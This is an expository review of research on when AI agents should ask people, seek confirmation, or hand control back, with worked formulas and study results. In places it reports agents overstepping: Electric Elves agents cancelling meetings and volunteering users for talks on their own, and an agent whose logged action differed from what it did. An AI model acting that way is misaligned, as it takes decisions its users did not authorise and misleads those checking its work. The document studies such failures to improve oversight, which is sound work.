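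Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search baggage images for weapons with an automated aid. When the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, on-off and likelihood alarms gave similar results. When it was right 90% of the time, students with the likelihood alarm did worse than those with the on-off alarm, and worse than the aid alone. Perhaps the uncertain messages encouraged them to overrule good advice. Each accuracy level had only six students, so the result needs repeating.

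Likelihood alerts therefore look promising for people who have to divide their attention, but designers should test them with the actual users and workload. These alerts show how likely a problem is but not how much harm missing it would do, and a person needs both to decide whether to check. In the red and amber example, if each check takes two minutes and each miss wastes ten hours, checking all 1,797 amber alerts would take about 60 hours and save 190. A person who saw only that 99% of them were false would probably ignore them.

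## When should an agent ask a person instead of deciding for itself?

A question from an AI agent usually concerns something the agent could decide alone, perhaps badly, whereas an alarm concerns a problem the operator has to deal with anyway. To judge whether the question is worth asking, the agent has to compare its own decision with the one the person would make, allowing for the chance that the person is busy, out of the room or mistaken.

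### The agents that ran a research group's meetings

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri et al.) describes Electric Elves, a project in which a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software agents in 2000. Each agent, named Friday, rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered its user to give talks, and ordered lunch.

The hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had only a calendar and some location data. But asking took the user's time, and colleagues might be waiting in the meeting room until the user replied.

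The first version of the agent learned from its user when to ask. It suggested an action, such as a five-minute delay, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports a two-week trial with five people. One user, whose agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, let it decide everything, while another saw repeated errors and let their agent decide nothing.

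A more serious problem soon appeared. When Friday's rules told it to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely, and the user's colleagues waited too. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Once the system was running around the clock, it made several memorable mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
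- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give.

The time limit solved the waiting problem by making Friday take the decisions it had learned to leave to its user. The limit was also five minutes for every decision, whether the user was at a desk or on a plane, and whether a mistake would cause a short delay or a cancelled meeting.

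### Ask, buy time or decide

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced the single hand-over with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. At each step, the agent asks the person, buys time, or decides for itself. For example, Friday could ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and finally decide for itself. The sequence ends as soon as the user or the agent decides.

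To choose among strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each. For a strategy of asking and then deciding alone at time T, a simplified version of the formula is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

- Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's. Each combines the chance of a mistake with the harm it would do.
- p(t) is the response-time distribution, which gives the chance of an answer at each moment.
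- W(t) is the cost of having waited until time t.

The integral adds up the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second part covers the case in which the agent has to decide. The agent can also delay the deadline, which lowers the t in W(t) but has drawbacks. For example, postponing a meeting spares people from sitting in an empty room but disrupts their other plans.

In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 3. Waiting loses 1 point after five minutes, and the loss doubles every five minutes after that. A user at a desk has a 50% chance of answering in each five-minute period, and a user who is out has a 10% chance.

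| Strategy | User at a desk | User out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Ask, then decide after 15 minutes | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Ask, then decide after an hour | 3.5 | −715 |

Fifteen minutes is the best limit when the user is at a desk. When the user is out, Friday should not ask at all, even though the user would make a much better decision.

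The real differences in response time were larger. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld computer, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a utility of 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone.

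Under this model, an agent should stop waiting for a person and decide for itself when the expected harm from further delay exceeds how much better the person's decision would be than its own. If each minute of delay does the same harm and the chance of an answer never changes, an agent that was right to ask at the start should keep waiting. This supports leaving a coding agent paused until the developer approves a deletion, unless someone needs the result by a particular time.

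Higher stakes can lead an agent to ask more questions or fewer. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday's plan called for more questions at first and then for fewer. Friday could decide alone when the penalty was low because its mistakes did little harm. It also decided alone when the penalty was very high, even though its decisions were poor, because it could not risk waiting for a reply. If an agent has to act quickly and a mistake would be serious, it needs a way to gain time, because a better policy for asking won't help much.

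### Seven months in the office

The researchers turned the model into a table that gave the best action for each of 2,800 situations per meeting. Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for up to ten users. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. A related agent chose the speaker for research meetings by auction. It decided five of seven auctions, and a person decided the other two.

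None of the four kinds of disaster happened again. Friday's remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Users could also set constraints that overruled the calculation. Some banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could require Friday to ask before acting when a meeting was less than five minutes away.

People also adapted to the agents. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users felt they had less privacy because the agents posted users' locations on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) count privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons.

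Months of daily use are much stronger evidence than a simulation, but there was no comparison group, and the users included Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, who understood the system and wanted it to work. In the model, any answer from a user was correct. That assumption is reasonable when the agent asks whether that user will be late, but much less reasonable when it asks whether a long command is safe.

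### An interruption should benefit the pair

Friday's questions could fail because nobody answered. A person can also read a request and turn it down, which wastes the interruption. Kamar and Grosz studied this problem with a model that adds up what an interruption does to both partners and interrupts only if the total is positive. Kamar and Grosz (2007), in *Applying MDP Approaches for Estimating Outcome of Interaction in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings*, set out the method, which later became DECOP:

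benefit = (person's expected score if interrupted − if not) + (agent's expected score if interrupted − if not)

Answering an agent's question usually sets back the person's own work, but the two can still make more progress overall. If a developer loses 1 point of progress and the agent gains 4.5, the pair gains 3.5.

Calculating the best joint plan for two partners is too slow for all but tiny problems. DECOP avoids this by treating the partners as independent except during the interruption. It solves a separate problem for each partner and adds the results. The sum is exact when only one interruption is possible and approximate otherwise. *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities For Effective Human-Computer Teamwork* extends the idea to a wider class of tasks in which partners mostly work independently.

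*Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) tested whether people would accept the requests that DECOP rates as worthwhile. Twenty-six people played 768 short games with a computer partner. Each player chased a moving goal around a board of 36 squares and earned 10 points for each catch. The person could see both goals. The computer could see its own goal only at the start, and could interrupt once per game to ask the person where the goal was. If the person agreed, both players lost a turn. Their scores were shared, so a perfectly rational person would accept every request that raised the total.

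The researchers told people in some games that their partner was human, although it was always the computer. The table shows the percentage of requests people accepted.

| Benefit to the pair | "Computer" partner: early / middle / late in the game | "Human" partner: early / middle / late in the game |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 points | 16 / 16 / 41 | 0 / 11 / 44 |
| 1.0 | 27 / 70 / 81 | 72 / 94 / 100 |
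| 3.5 | 91 / 97 / 79 | 91 / 94 / 88 |
| 6.0 | 91 / 95 / 95 | 100 / 88 / 100 |

People recognized clear benefits well but had trouble with small ones. Early in the game, they accepted only 27% of requests worth 1 point from a "computer", compared with 72% from a "human". They were also more likely to accept small losses late in the game, when a lost turn hurt them less. How much they stood to lose predicted their answers better than how much their partner stood to gain. One participant explained, "I always wanted the sure thing for myself."

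This is a problem for an agent that interrupts whenever the joint benefit is positive. A developer may refuse a request that would help the project a little, because the disruption is easier to see than the benefit. The agent would then do better to ask only when the benefit is larger, or to explain why it needs the answer. The experiment measured only whether people accepted requests. When they did, the game automatically gave the computer the correct location, so nobody could give a careless answer.

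### What is an answer worth?

Friday's designers had to estimate the quality of a person's decision. An agent that is unsure what its user wants can use decision theory to calculate the value of asking from its own uncertainty. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents built on language models.

Suppose the agent has a set of possible user intentions, θ, and a probability b(θ) for each. U(θ, a) is the payoff from action a if the intention is θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is:

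V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

If it asks question q first, each possible answer y would change its probabilities to b_y, and it could then choose the best action for those. Averaging over the answers gives the value of acting after the question. The value of information (VoI) is the improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value of information (VoI) if that value exceeds the cost of asking, c. It uses the answer to update its probabilities, then repeats the calculation. It acts when no remaining question has a VoI above c.

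Suppose the agent is 80% sure which of two things its user wants, and the user's answer would settle the matter.

| | Serious task | Trivial task |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if right / wrong | 10 / −20 | 1 / 0 |
| Expected payoff from acting now | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Expected payoff after an answer | 10 | 1 |
| Value of the answer | 6 | 0.2 |

If asking carries a 1-point penalty, the agent should ask about the serious task and guess at the trivial one. A fixed confidence threshold can't produce that result. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask about both tasks, and one with a 75% threshold would guess at both.

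As with alarms, the right threshold depends on the stakes. In this example, an answer is worth the chance of being wrong multiplied by the gap between the two payoffs, so the agent should ask when:

1 − confidence > c / (payoff if right − payoff if wrong)

With a question cost of 0.1, the agent should ask about the serious task unless it is at least 99.7% sure, and about the trivial task unless it is at least 90% sure. The formula assumes that the agent has to act. If it can also do nothing, it can limit its losses that way, and the person's answer can be worth less.

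A question also has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. An agent about to delete old branches might be unsure why the developer wants them gone. Asking would reduce its uncertainty, but would be worthwhile only if some reasons would change which branches it deletes.

The value of an answer falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If the user's answer about the serious task is correct 90% of the time, it is worth 3 points instead of 6. If it is correct 80% of the time, it is no more reliable than the agent's own guess, so it is worth nothing unless the agent can choose not to act when the two conflict.

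### Checking the claims against the tables

Dong and colleagues had language models supply every estimate in the rule. The model suggested questions, predicted how a user with each intention would answer, and revised the probabilities after each imagined answer. To keep this manageable, the agent could ask only closed questions, such as yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones. The researchers tested the method in four domains, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

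- In Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 conditions, for a reward of 10.
- In flight recommendation, it saw five of a traveller's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer.
- In online shopping, it had to buy the right product after the researchers had removed details from the request, turning "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" into "a t-shirt".

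The four rival methods were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking whenever the model felt unsure, and asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tried several settings of the fixed number and the threshold and compared their method with the best result, which is a demanding comparison because nobody deploying an agent would know the best setting in advance.

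The rule worked as intended in two examples. In an animal-guessing task with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the VoI agent stopped asking when it was 55% sure and guessed correctly. A second agent, which kept asking until it was 90% sure, reached the same answer after 17 questions. In a diagnosis task, the second agent reached 90% confidence in the wrong condition and stopped, while the VoI agent asked several more questions and found the right one. But these are only two cases, and the researchers chose them as illustrations.

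They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, by as much as 1.36 points "in high-cost settings". The paper's tables are less favourable. The first one varies the cost of a question for Gemini on a mixture of animal games and diagnoses:

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | VoI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
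| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The method's gain of 1.36 comes at the middle cost, and it lost at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than an agent that never asked. An agent that correctly estimated the value of its questions would avoid this, because it would ask only when it expected the benefit to exceed the cost. The method must have overestimated the value of the answers.

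The other tables give 12 comparisons, covering three tasks, two costs and two models. The VoI agent won seven, tied two and lost three. Two of the losses were in online shopping, by 0.02 points or less. The third was on the mixed task, where the VoI agent scored 14.14 with GPT-4.1 and a rival scored 14.40 by asking up to 20 questions every time. In total, the method matched or beat the best rival in 12 of the 17 published comparisons, not 18 of 20. Two tables also give different scores for the VoI agent with Gemini on the mixed task at a cost of 0.01 (8.64 and 7.38).

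Even so, a method that needs no tuning did about as well as the best of many tuned ones, and often better, when the penalty for asking was low. It was weakest when the penalty was high, which is when performance matters most for a busy supervisor.

### Asking or being corrected

A user who gets the wrong chart from an agent can ask for a different one. Dong and colleagues leave this out, because they assume that the interaction ends once the agent acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections. Its method, REVOIR, compares the expected result of asking first with that of acting first and learning from any correction.

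Suppose an agent is 80% sure which chart its user wants. Answering a question would take the user two minutes, and correcting a wrong chart would take three. If the agent doesn't ask, the user will spend an average of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 minutes, on corrections, so the agent should make the chart. If a mistake would instead take ten hours to undo, the average would be two hours and the agent should ask. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so its decision should also depend on how easily the user can reverse the result.

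The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a second language model playing the user. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed less total help, counting questions and corrections, when users could correct it than when they couldn't. The other methods asked more questions when users could correct them, and received corrections as well.

In a second test, an agent had to prepare meals without knowing the user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' tastes, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched the agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

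Letting a model reason longer did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions when the researchers set its reasoning effort above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra effort to work out a better answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

### When do people ask?

People face the same choice when a colleague gives them an unclear instruction. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether people consider both uncertainty and cost.

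The first experiment put 125 people in situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. The researchers varied the length of the list and whether the customer's preference was easy to guess. People asked more often when the preference was unclear, but only if the list was long. When it was short, they tended to list everything.

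The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse a person expects to do by acting now than by acting with full information, and so equals the value of a perfect answer. In their model, listing everything carries a fixed penalty for wasted effort, and guessing carries an expected penalty equal to the probability of being wrong. Expected regret is the smaller of the two. With the values that best fit the data, it matches the pattern in people's questions. It is 0.32 for a long list and an unclear preference, 0.17 for a long list and an obvious preference, and 0.11 for a short list with either kind of preference.

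In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty raised the ratings by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty did not raise them further. More serious mistakes raised them by only about 4 points. People therefore seem to respond to stakes in the direction the theory predicts, but much less strongly than a VoI calculation would require.

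The situations were imagined, and people might be more careful with a real sledgehammer. Tsvilodub and colleagues also did not vary how much trouble asking would cause, so the experiments can't show how people weigh the benefit of asking against a colleague's time.

### Who sets the cost of a question?

The method from Dong and colleagues requires someone to choose c, the cost of a question, although they describe it as free of parameters because nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. The choice of c largely determines how often the agent asks. In the serious task from the worked example, the agent would ask if c were 5 and guess if c were 7. The method provides no way to determine which value is right for a developer in the middle of a review.

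An interruption cost is easier to explain than a confidence threshold, since a team can more easily discuss what two minutes of a developer's time is worth than whether 85% confidence is enough. The bother models and Horvitz's estimates of attention could supply a cost that changes with the person's situation. Dong and colleagues instead assign the same cost to every question, however many the agent has already asked. The cost should also rise when several agents need the same person's attention, and it may be lower at a planned check during a long task.

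Telling the agent the true penalty for a question did not always produce the best result either. On flight tasks with a penalty of 0.05 per question, a GPT-4.1 agent that knew the penalty scored 0.25. One that believed it was only 0.01 asked more questions and scored 0.28.

### Users who always answer

The tests of both language-model methods mostly used simulated users, who replied at once, were always available, and did not get annoyed. The tests therefore left out the problem that caused Friday so much trouble, people who do not respond. If an answer worth 6 points has only a 50% chance of arriving before the agent has to act, asking is worth 3 points, minus the points lost by waiting. An agent that uses the VoI rule at work would therefore need something like Friday's response-time distribution.

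Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judges, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That is good enough for comparing methods, but the judges still disagreed with the simulation about one time in five. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

### Agents that misjudge what they know

An overconfident agent may fail to ask when it should. Suppose the agent with the serious task believes it is 95% sure when it should be 80% sure. It would value an answer at 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, when the answer is worth 0.20 × 30 = 6 points. With a question cost of 2, it would act without asking and lose, on average, 4 points more than if it had asked.

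Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diagnoses, where mistakes mattered ten times as much. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, found that probabilities learned from one language model's answers did not carry over to another unless the planning allowed for both. A company that switches its agent to a new model may therefore need to recheck its estimates.

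Agents can also miss possibilities altogether. If it never occurs to the coding agent that "old branches" might mean only the local ones, it gives that meaning no probability, so asking about it appears to have no value. The VoI rule can weigh only the uncertainties an agent has noticed, but a safeguard for serious actions must also work when the agent has missed one.

### Questions that are useful only together

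Both language-model methods estimate only how much the next answer would help the agent choose what to do. If that doesn't justify interrupting the person, the agent stops asking. This fails when the agent needs two answers to settle a decision and neither would help alone, because it stops before getting both.

Suppose an agent must decide whether two servers run the same version of a program, and each is equally likely to have the old version or the new one. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Learning the version on only one server leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so an agent that looks one question ahead expects to lose 0.1 by asking and never starts. An agent that looks two questions ahead asks both, because the two answers together raise its expected score by 1 point, for a net gain of 0.8 after subtracting 0.2 for the questions.

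The computation needed grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With 20 possible yes-or-no questions, there are about 40 question-and-answer combinations to consider one step ahead, 1,600 two steps ahead and 64,000 three steps ahead. Sengupta studies a method that needs less computation, which scores each question by how much it reveals about the underlying situation instead of the final decision. In the server example, the situation is the pair of versions. The first question reveals one of them, so the agent has a reason to ask it.

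On one set of simulated tasks, a version of this method scored within about 0.003 points of a full three-question search while doing about a twelfth of the work. But the result depends on how the designer describes the situation. In an example with the same structure as the two servers, adding an irrelevant detail to the description gave the agent a third question, whose answer would reveal a lot about the situation but wouldn't help with the decision. That addition reduced the method's gain to zero.

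For many everyday questions, planning one question ahead may be nearly enough. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports training language models to plan two or three questions ahead in an animal guessing game. Over three questions, the best of them gained 0.0116 nats (a unit of information) more per question than a model trained to plan one ahead. A yes-or-no answer can provide up to 0.69 nats, so the improvement was less than 2% of the maximum. Most questions about an animal are useful by themselves, but checking whether a deletion is safe may require knowing both what a branch contains and whether anyone has another copy.

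## How often should an agent stop for confirmation during a long task?

An agent that doesn't realize it has misread its instructions won't stop to ask about them, even if it weighs the value of asking. Planned confirmation points can catch this kind of error because the agent pauses partway through a long task for the user to check the work so far, whether or not it has a question. Checking after every step wastes time, but checking only at the end lets an early error spoil the work that follows.

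### Twenty steps and a one-minute check

Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. The user checks the work after every k steps. Each check takes one minute and always reveals any error in those k steps. If there is an error, the agent redoes all k steps.

A block of k steps is free of errors with probability 0.95^k, so the agent needs 1/0.95^k attempts on average to get it right. Each attempt takes k minutes of work and one minute of checking, and there are 20/k blocks:

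expected time = (20/k) × (k + 1) / 0.95^k

| Steps between checks | Chance that a block is right first time | Expected total (minutes) | Agent working | User checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 42 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 81% | 31 | 24.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 60% | 37 | 33.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 36% | 59 | 55.8 | 2.8 |

Checking every four steps gives the shortest total time, though checking every five steps takes only about 20 seconds longer. Checking only at the end nearly doubles the total time, because the agent has to do the whole task 2.8 times on average.

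The total counts a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the user's. A developer with other work to do may value their own time more, and checking every ten steps takes about half as much of it as checking every four. If a minute of the agent's time matters only a tenth as much as a minute of the developer's, ten steps is the best of the four intervals.

### The square-root rule

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best interval for any error rate and any cost of checking:

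k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

Here c is the time a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step. With the figures above, k* is about 3.9. When errors are rare and checks are short, the formula is close to √(c/ε), so a check that takes four times as long should happen about half as often.

Engineers use a similar rule, named after J. W. Young, to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains it as a balance between the time spent saving and the time lost to errors. Total waste is lowest when the two are about equal.

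Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, almost the same rate as in the example. When a check counted as one step, the formula predicted that checking every four steps would require the fewest steps in total, 24.4. The measured total was 24.2, and four was the best of the intervals tested. The formula also correctly predicted the best interval when a check counted as 4 or 16 steps. A program did the checking and made no mistakes, so the test supports the arithmetic but can't show how well a human checker would do.

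The time counted for each check should include the time lost to the interruption. In the earlier invented example, a request that took two minutes to answer took up 3.8 minutes of the developer's time once the extra errors in their own work were counted. Using 3.8 minutes instead of 2 lengthens the best interval between checks from about five steps to seven.

The formula also assumes that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that if checking ten steps took ten times as long as checking one, the best interval would be a single step. As with bundled messages, grouping steps saves time only because part of the time each stop takes is fixed.

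### How people check an agent's work

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, based their model on observing eight participants, who each supervised AI agents on five tasks: booking travel, filling a shopping cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. On most tasks, participants could check the agents' work only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked this, but checking everything did not appeal either. One said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

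The participants mostly followed the same sequence. They confirmed whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from that point. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

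Errors could be hard to diagnose because the agent's description of a step did not always match what it had done. In one travel task, the list of actions showed a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error, though in two of these, both involving hotel bookings, it was debatable whether the agent had chosen badly.

### From a habit to a schedule

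Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a scheduling problem. After each step, the system either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected remaining time is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

- C is the time to confirm the result at step j.
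- D is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis.
- F is the time to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- V is the shortest expected time from a confirmed step to the end of the task.

An algorithm starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check after each earlier point.

The simplified example assumes that the agent redoes every step in a block that contains an error. In this model, the agent instead redoes only the first wrong step and those after it, but the user has to spend time finding that step. If the error is in the last of 20 steps, the agent redoes one step, but the user may have to inspect all 20.

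The difference affects how many checks are worthwhile. For a 16-step image-editing task in which each step succeeds 99% of the time, a single check at the end is best under Zhou and colleagues' model. With the same times for a step and a check, one in the middle would still be worthwhile under the simplified formula, though it would save only about 2%. Steps can also differ in Zhou and colleagues' model, so the checks need not be evenly spaced. When four steps in the middle of a task were less reliable than the rest, the schedule had more checks among them.

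The model makes four main assumptions:

- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well and has to review the steps in order.
- An error affects the steps that follow it.
- If the current step is right, all the earlier ones were too.

The last assumption fails when an error does not show in the result. An agent could email the invoices to the wrong person and still produce a correct spreadsheet, and a user who looked only at the spreadsheet would confirm the work.

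### Forty-eight people and a planted error

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and Overcooked tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The researchers varied the order and put the error in the same place both times.

The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, since users had fewer steps to consider.

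Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But they had no other work to disrupt, because between checks they just looked at a screen that showed the agent was working. The agent's working time made up 78% of the total, so a developer who could do something else while it worked would care less about shortening that time and more about each interruption.

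Every timed comparison also contained one planted error. At the accuracy rates the researchers used to set the schedule, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks in those runs would only add time. Other runs would have several errors, which might make the checks more useful than in the study. The 13.5% therefore measures how well the schedule handles one error, and the time saved in daily use could differ.

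The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when all the steps are alike. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best policy that placed checks at random used the same number of checks as their schedule and was only slightly slower.

### When one error makes another more likely

These calculations assume that an agent's reliability is known in advance. *Cadence* (2026) shows why a fixed interval can be wrong for a particular run. In its test, a language model inspected a coding agent's work at regular intervals and gave it advice. Of 155 tasks that the agent had failed without advice, it solved 23.9% when inspected every 3 steps and 14.2% when inspected every 15. Of 145 tasks that it had already solved alone, it solved fewer when inspections were more frequent, apparently because frequent advice hindered it.

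Nobody knows at the start which kind of run it will be, but recent errors may be a clue. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that misreads a failing test and so edits the wrong file. The edit produces misleading output, which makes the agent's next diagnosis worse.

They represent this with a self-exciting event rate, also called a Hawkes process. Every error raises the expected rate of further errors, and the increase then fades. In its simplest form:

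λ(t) = μ + q × Σ e^(−β(t − s))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of errors at time t.
- μ is the rate when there have been no recent errors.
- q is how much each error adds to the rate.
- β is how quickly that addition fades.
- The sum covers every earlier error, and s is the time at which it happened.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.6 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 2 an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. The rate is 2.6 an hour just after an error, 1.6 ten minutes later and almost back to normal after an hour. If each step and each check takes a minute, the square-root rule's exact formula gives a check every nine or ten steps at the normal rate and about every four just after an error. These intervals are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a constant error rate.

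### What the logs show

Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict later ones, using records of coding agents at work on GitHub. They distinguished between action errors and false beliefs about the project. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location after its own search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step.

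One fitted model used the history of errors, and another used only background information, such as the project and the time elapsed. On 78 sessions containing 52 errors, the history model predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. Spread over the 52 errors, that is a likelihood about 21% higher per error for the actual record.

Only eight of those sessions had more than one error, so the evidence of clustering comes from very few cases. Yan and colleagues had also explored the data before choosing this training-test split. On an earlier split with 26 test sessions, the gain in predicting timing was 1.9 nats and the interval included zero.

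The second, larger dataset covers 950 runs of 12 models on ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent's goals conflict with its constraints. Yan and colleagues looked for technical failures, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, and found them in 270 of 9,017 decisions. History improved the predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0. This result applies only to technical failures, not to violations of the constraints.

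Errors could cluster because one causes the next, or because some tasks are hard from start to finish. In either case, a recent error would be a useful warning. But if the task is simply hard, correcting one error won't make the next less likely.

Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that tests the causal explanation more directly. Putting wrong steps into a model's context made it less accurate on later steps, whatever the model's size. Versions that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may be weaker in agents that also do this.

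### When should a person take over?

The second half of Yan and colleagues' paper uses the error rate to decide who should be in charge. In human-directed work, a person chooses what to do and how carefully to check the AI's suggestions. In autonomous work, the AI chooses, with only a small automatic safeguard. Human direction takes more resources than autonomous work, and each handover takes some too. The controller can't observe the true error rate, so it keeps running scores that rise with each error and fade at different speeds. It uses these scores to decide how urgently to hand over control.

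This part of the model assumes that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another. There is no way to confirm this from the logs, because nobody varied the amount of checking. Yan and colleagues cite one study in which outside feedback, including feedback from people, improved code repair, and another in which models did not improve when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside help. These studies make the assumption plausible, but they do not show how much an hour of human checking reduces later errors.

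The controller's tests used a simulated project designed to make the assumption true. The score combined project quality with penalties for supervision and risk. When the project started with the AI working autonomously, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When it started under human direction, the learned policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge. A version without the fading scores did worse than constant human direction.

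The best amount of supervision depended strongly on the assumptions. These are the shares of time the policy gave to human direction when the project began autonomously:

| Simulation | Time under human direction |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 46% |
| Each error raises later risk half as much | 1% |
| Each error raises later risk 1.5 times as much | 74% |
| Fixed cost of human direction 25% lower | 76% |
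| Fixed cost of human direction 25% higher | 14% |

A team that doesn't know how strongly one error leads to another therefore can't use this model to set a staffing level. The more useful idea is to check closely after a cluster of errors, even if the work looks fine again, and less closely after a quiet period. This requires noticing errors promptly. The model assumes the supervisor sees every error as it happens, but a false belief about a project may go unnoticed for hours.

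### Steps that need a check first

A confirmation schedule designed to save time is based on the assumption that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. If the agent publishes a confidential file at step 13, a check after step 16 can't undo the disclosure to people who have already read it. A check after step 12 may not help either, because the first 12 steps can all be correct even if the next one is wrong. The user has to see the action itself before the agent carries it out.

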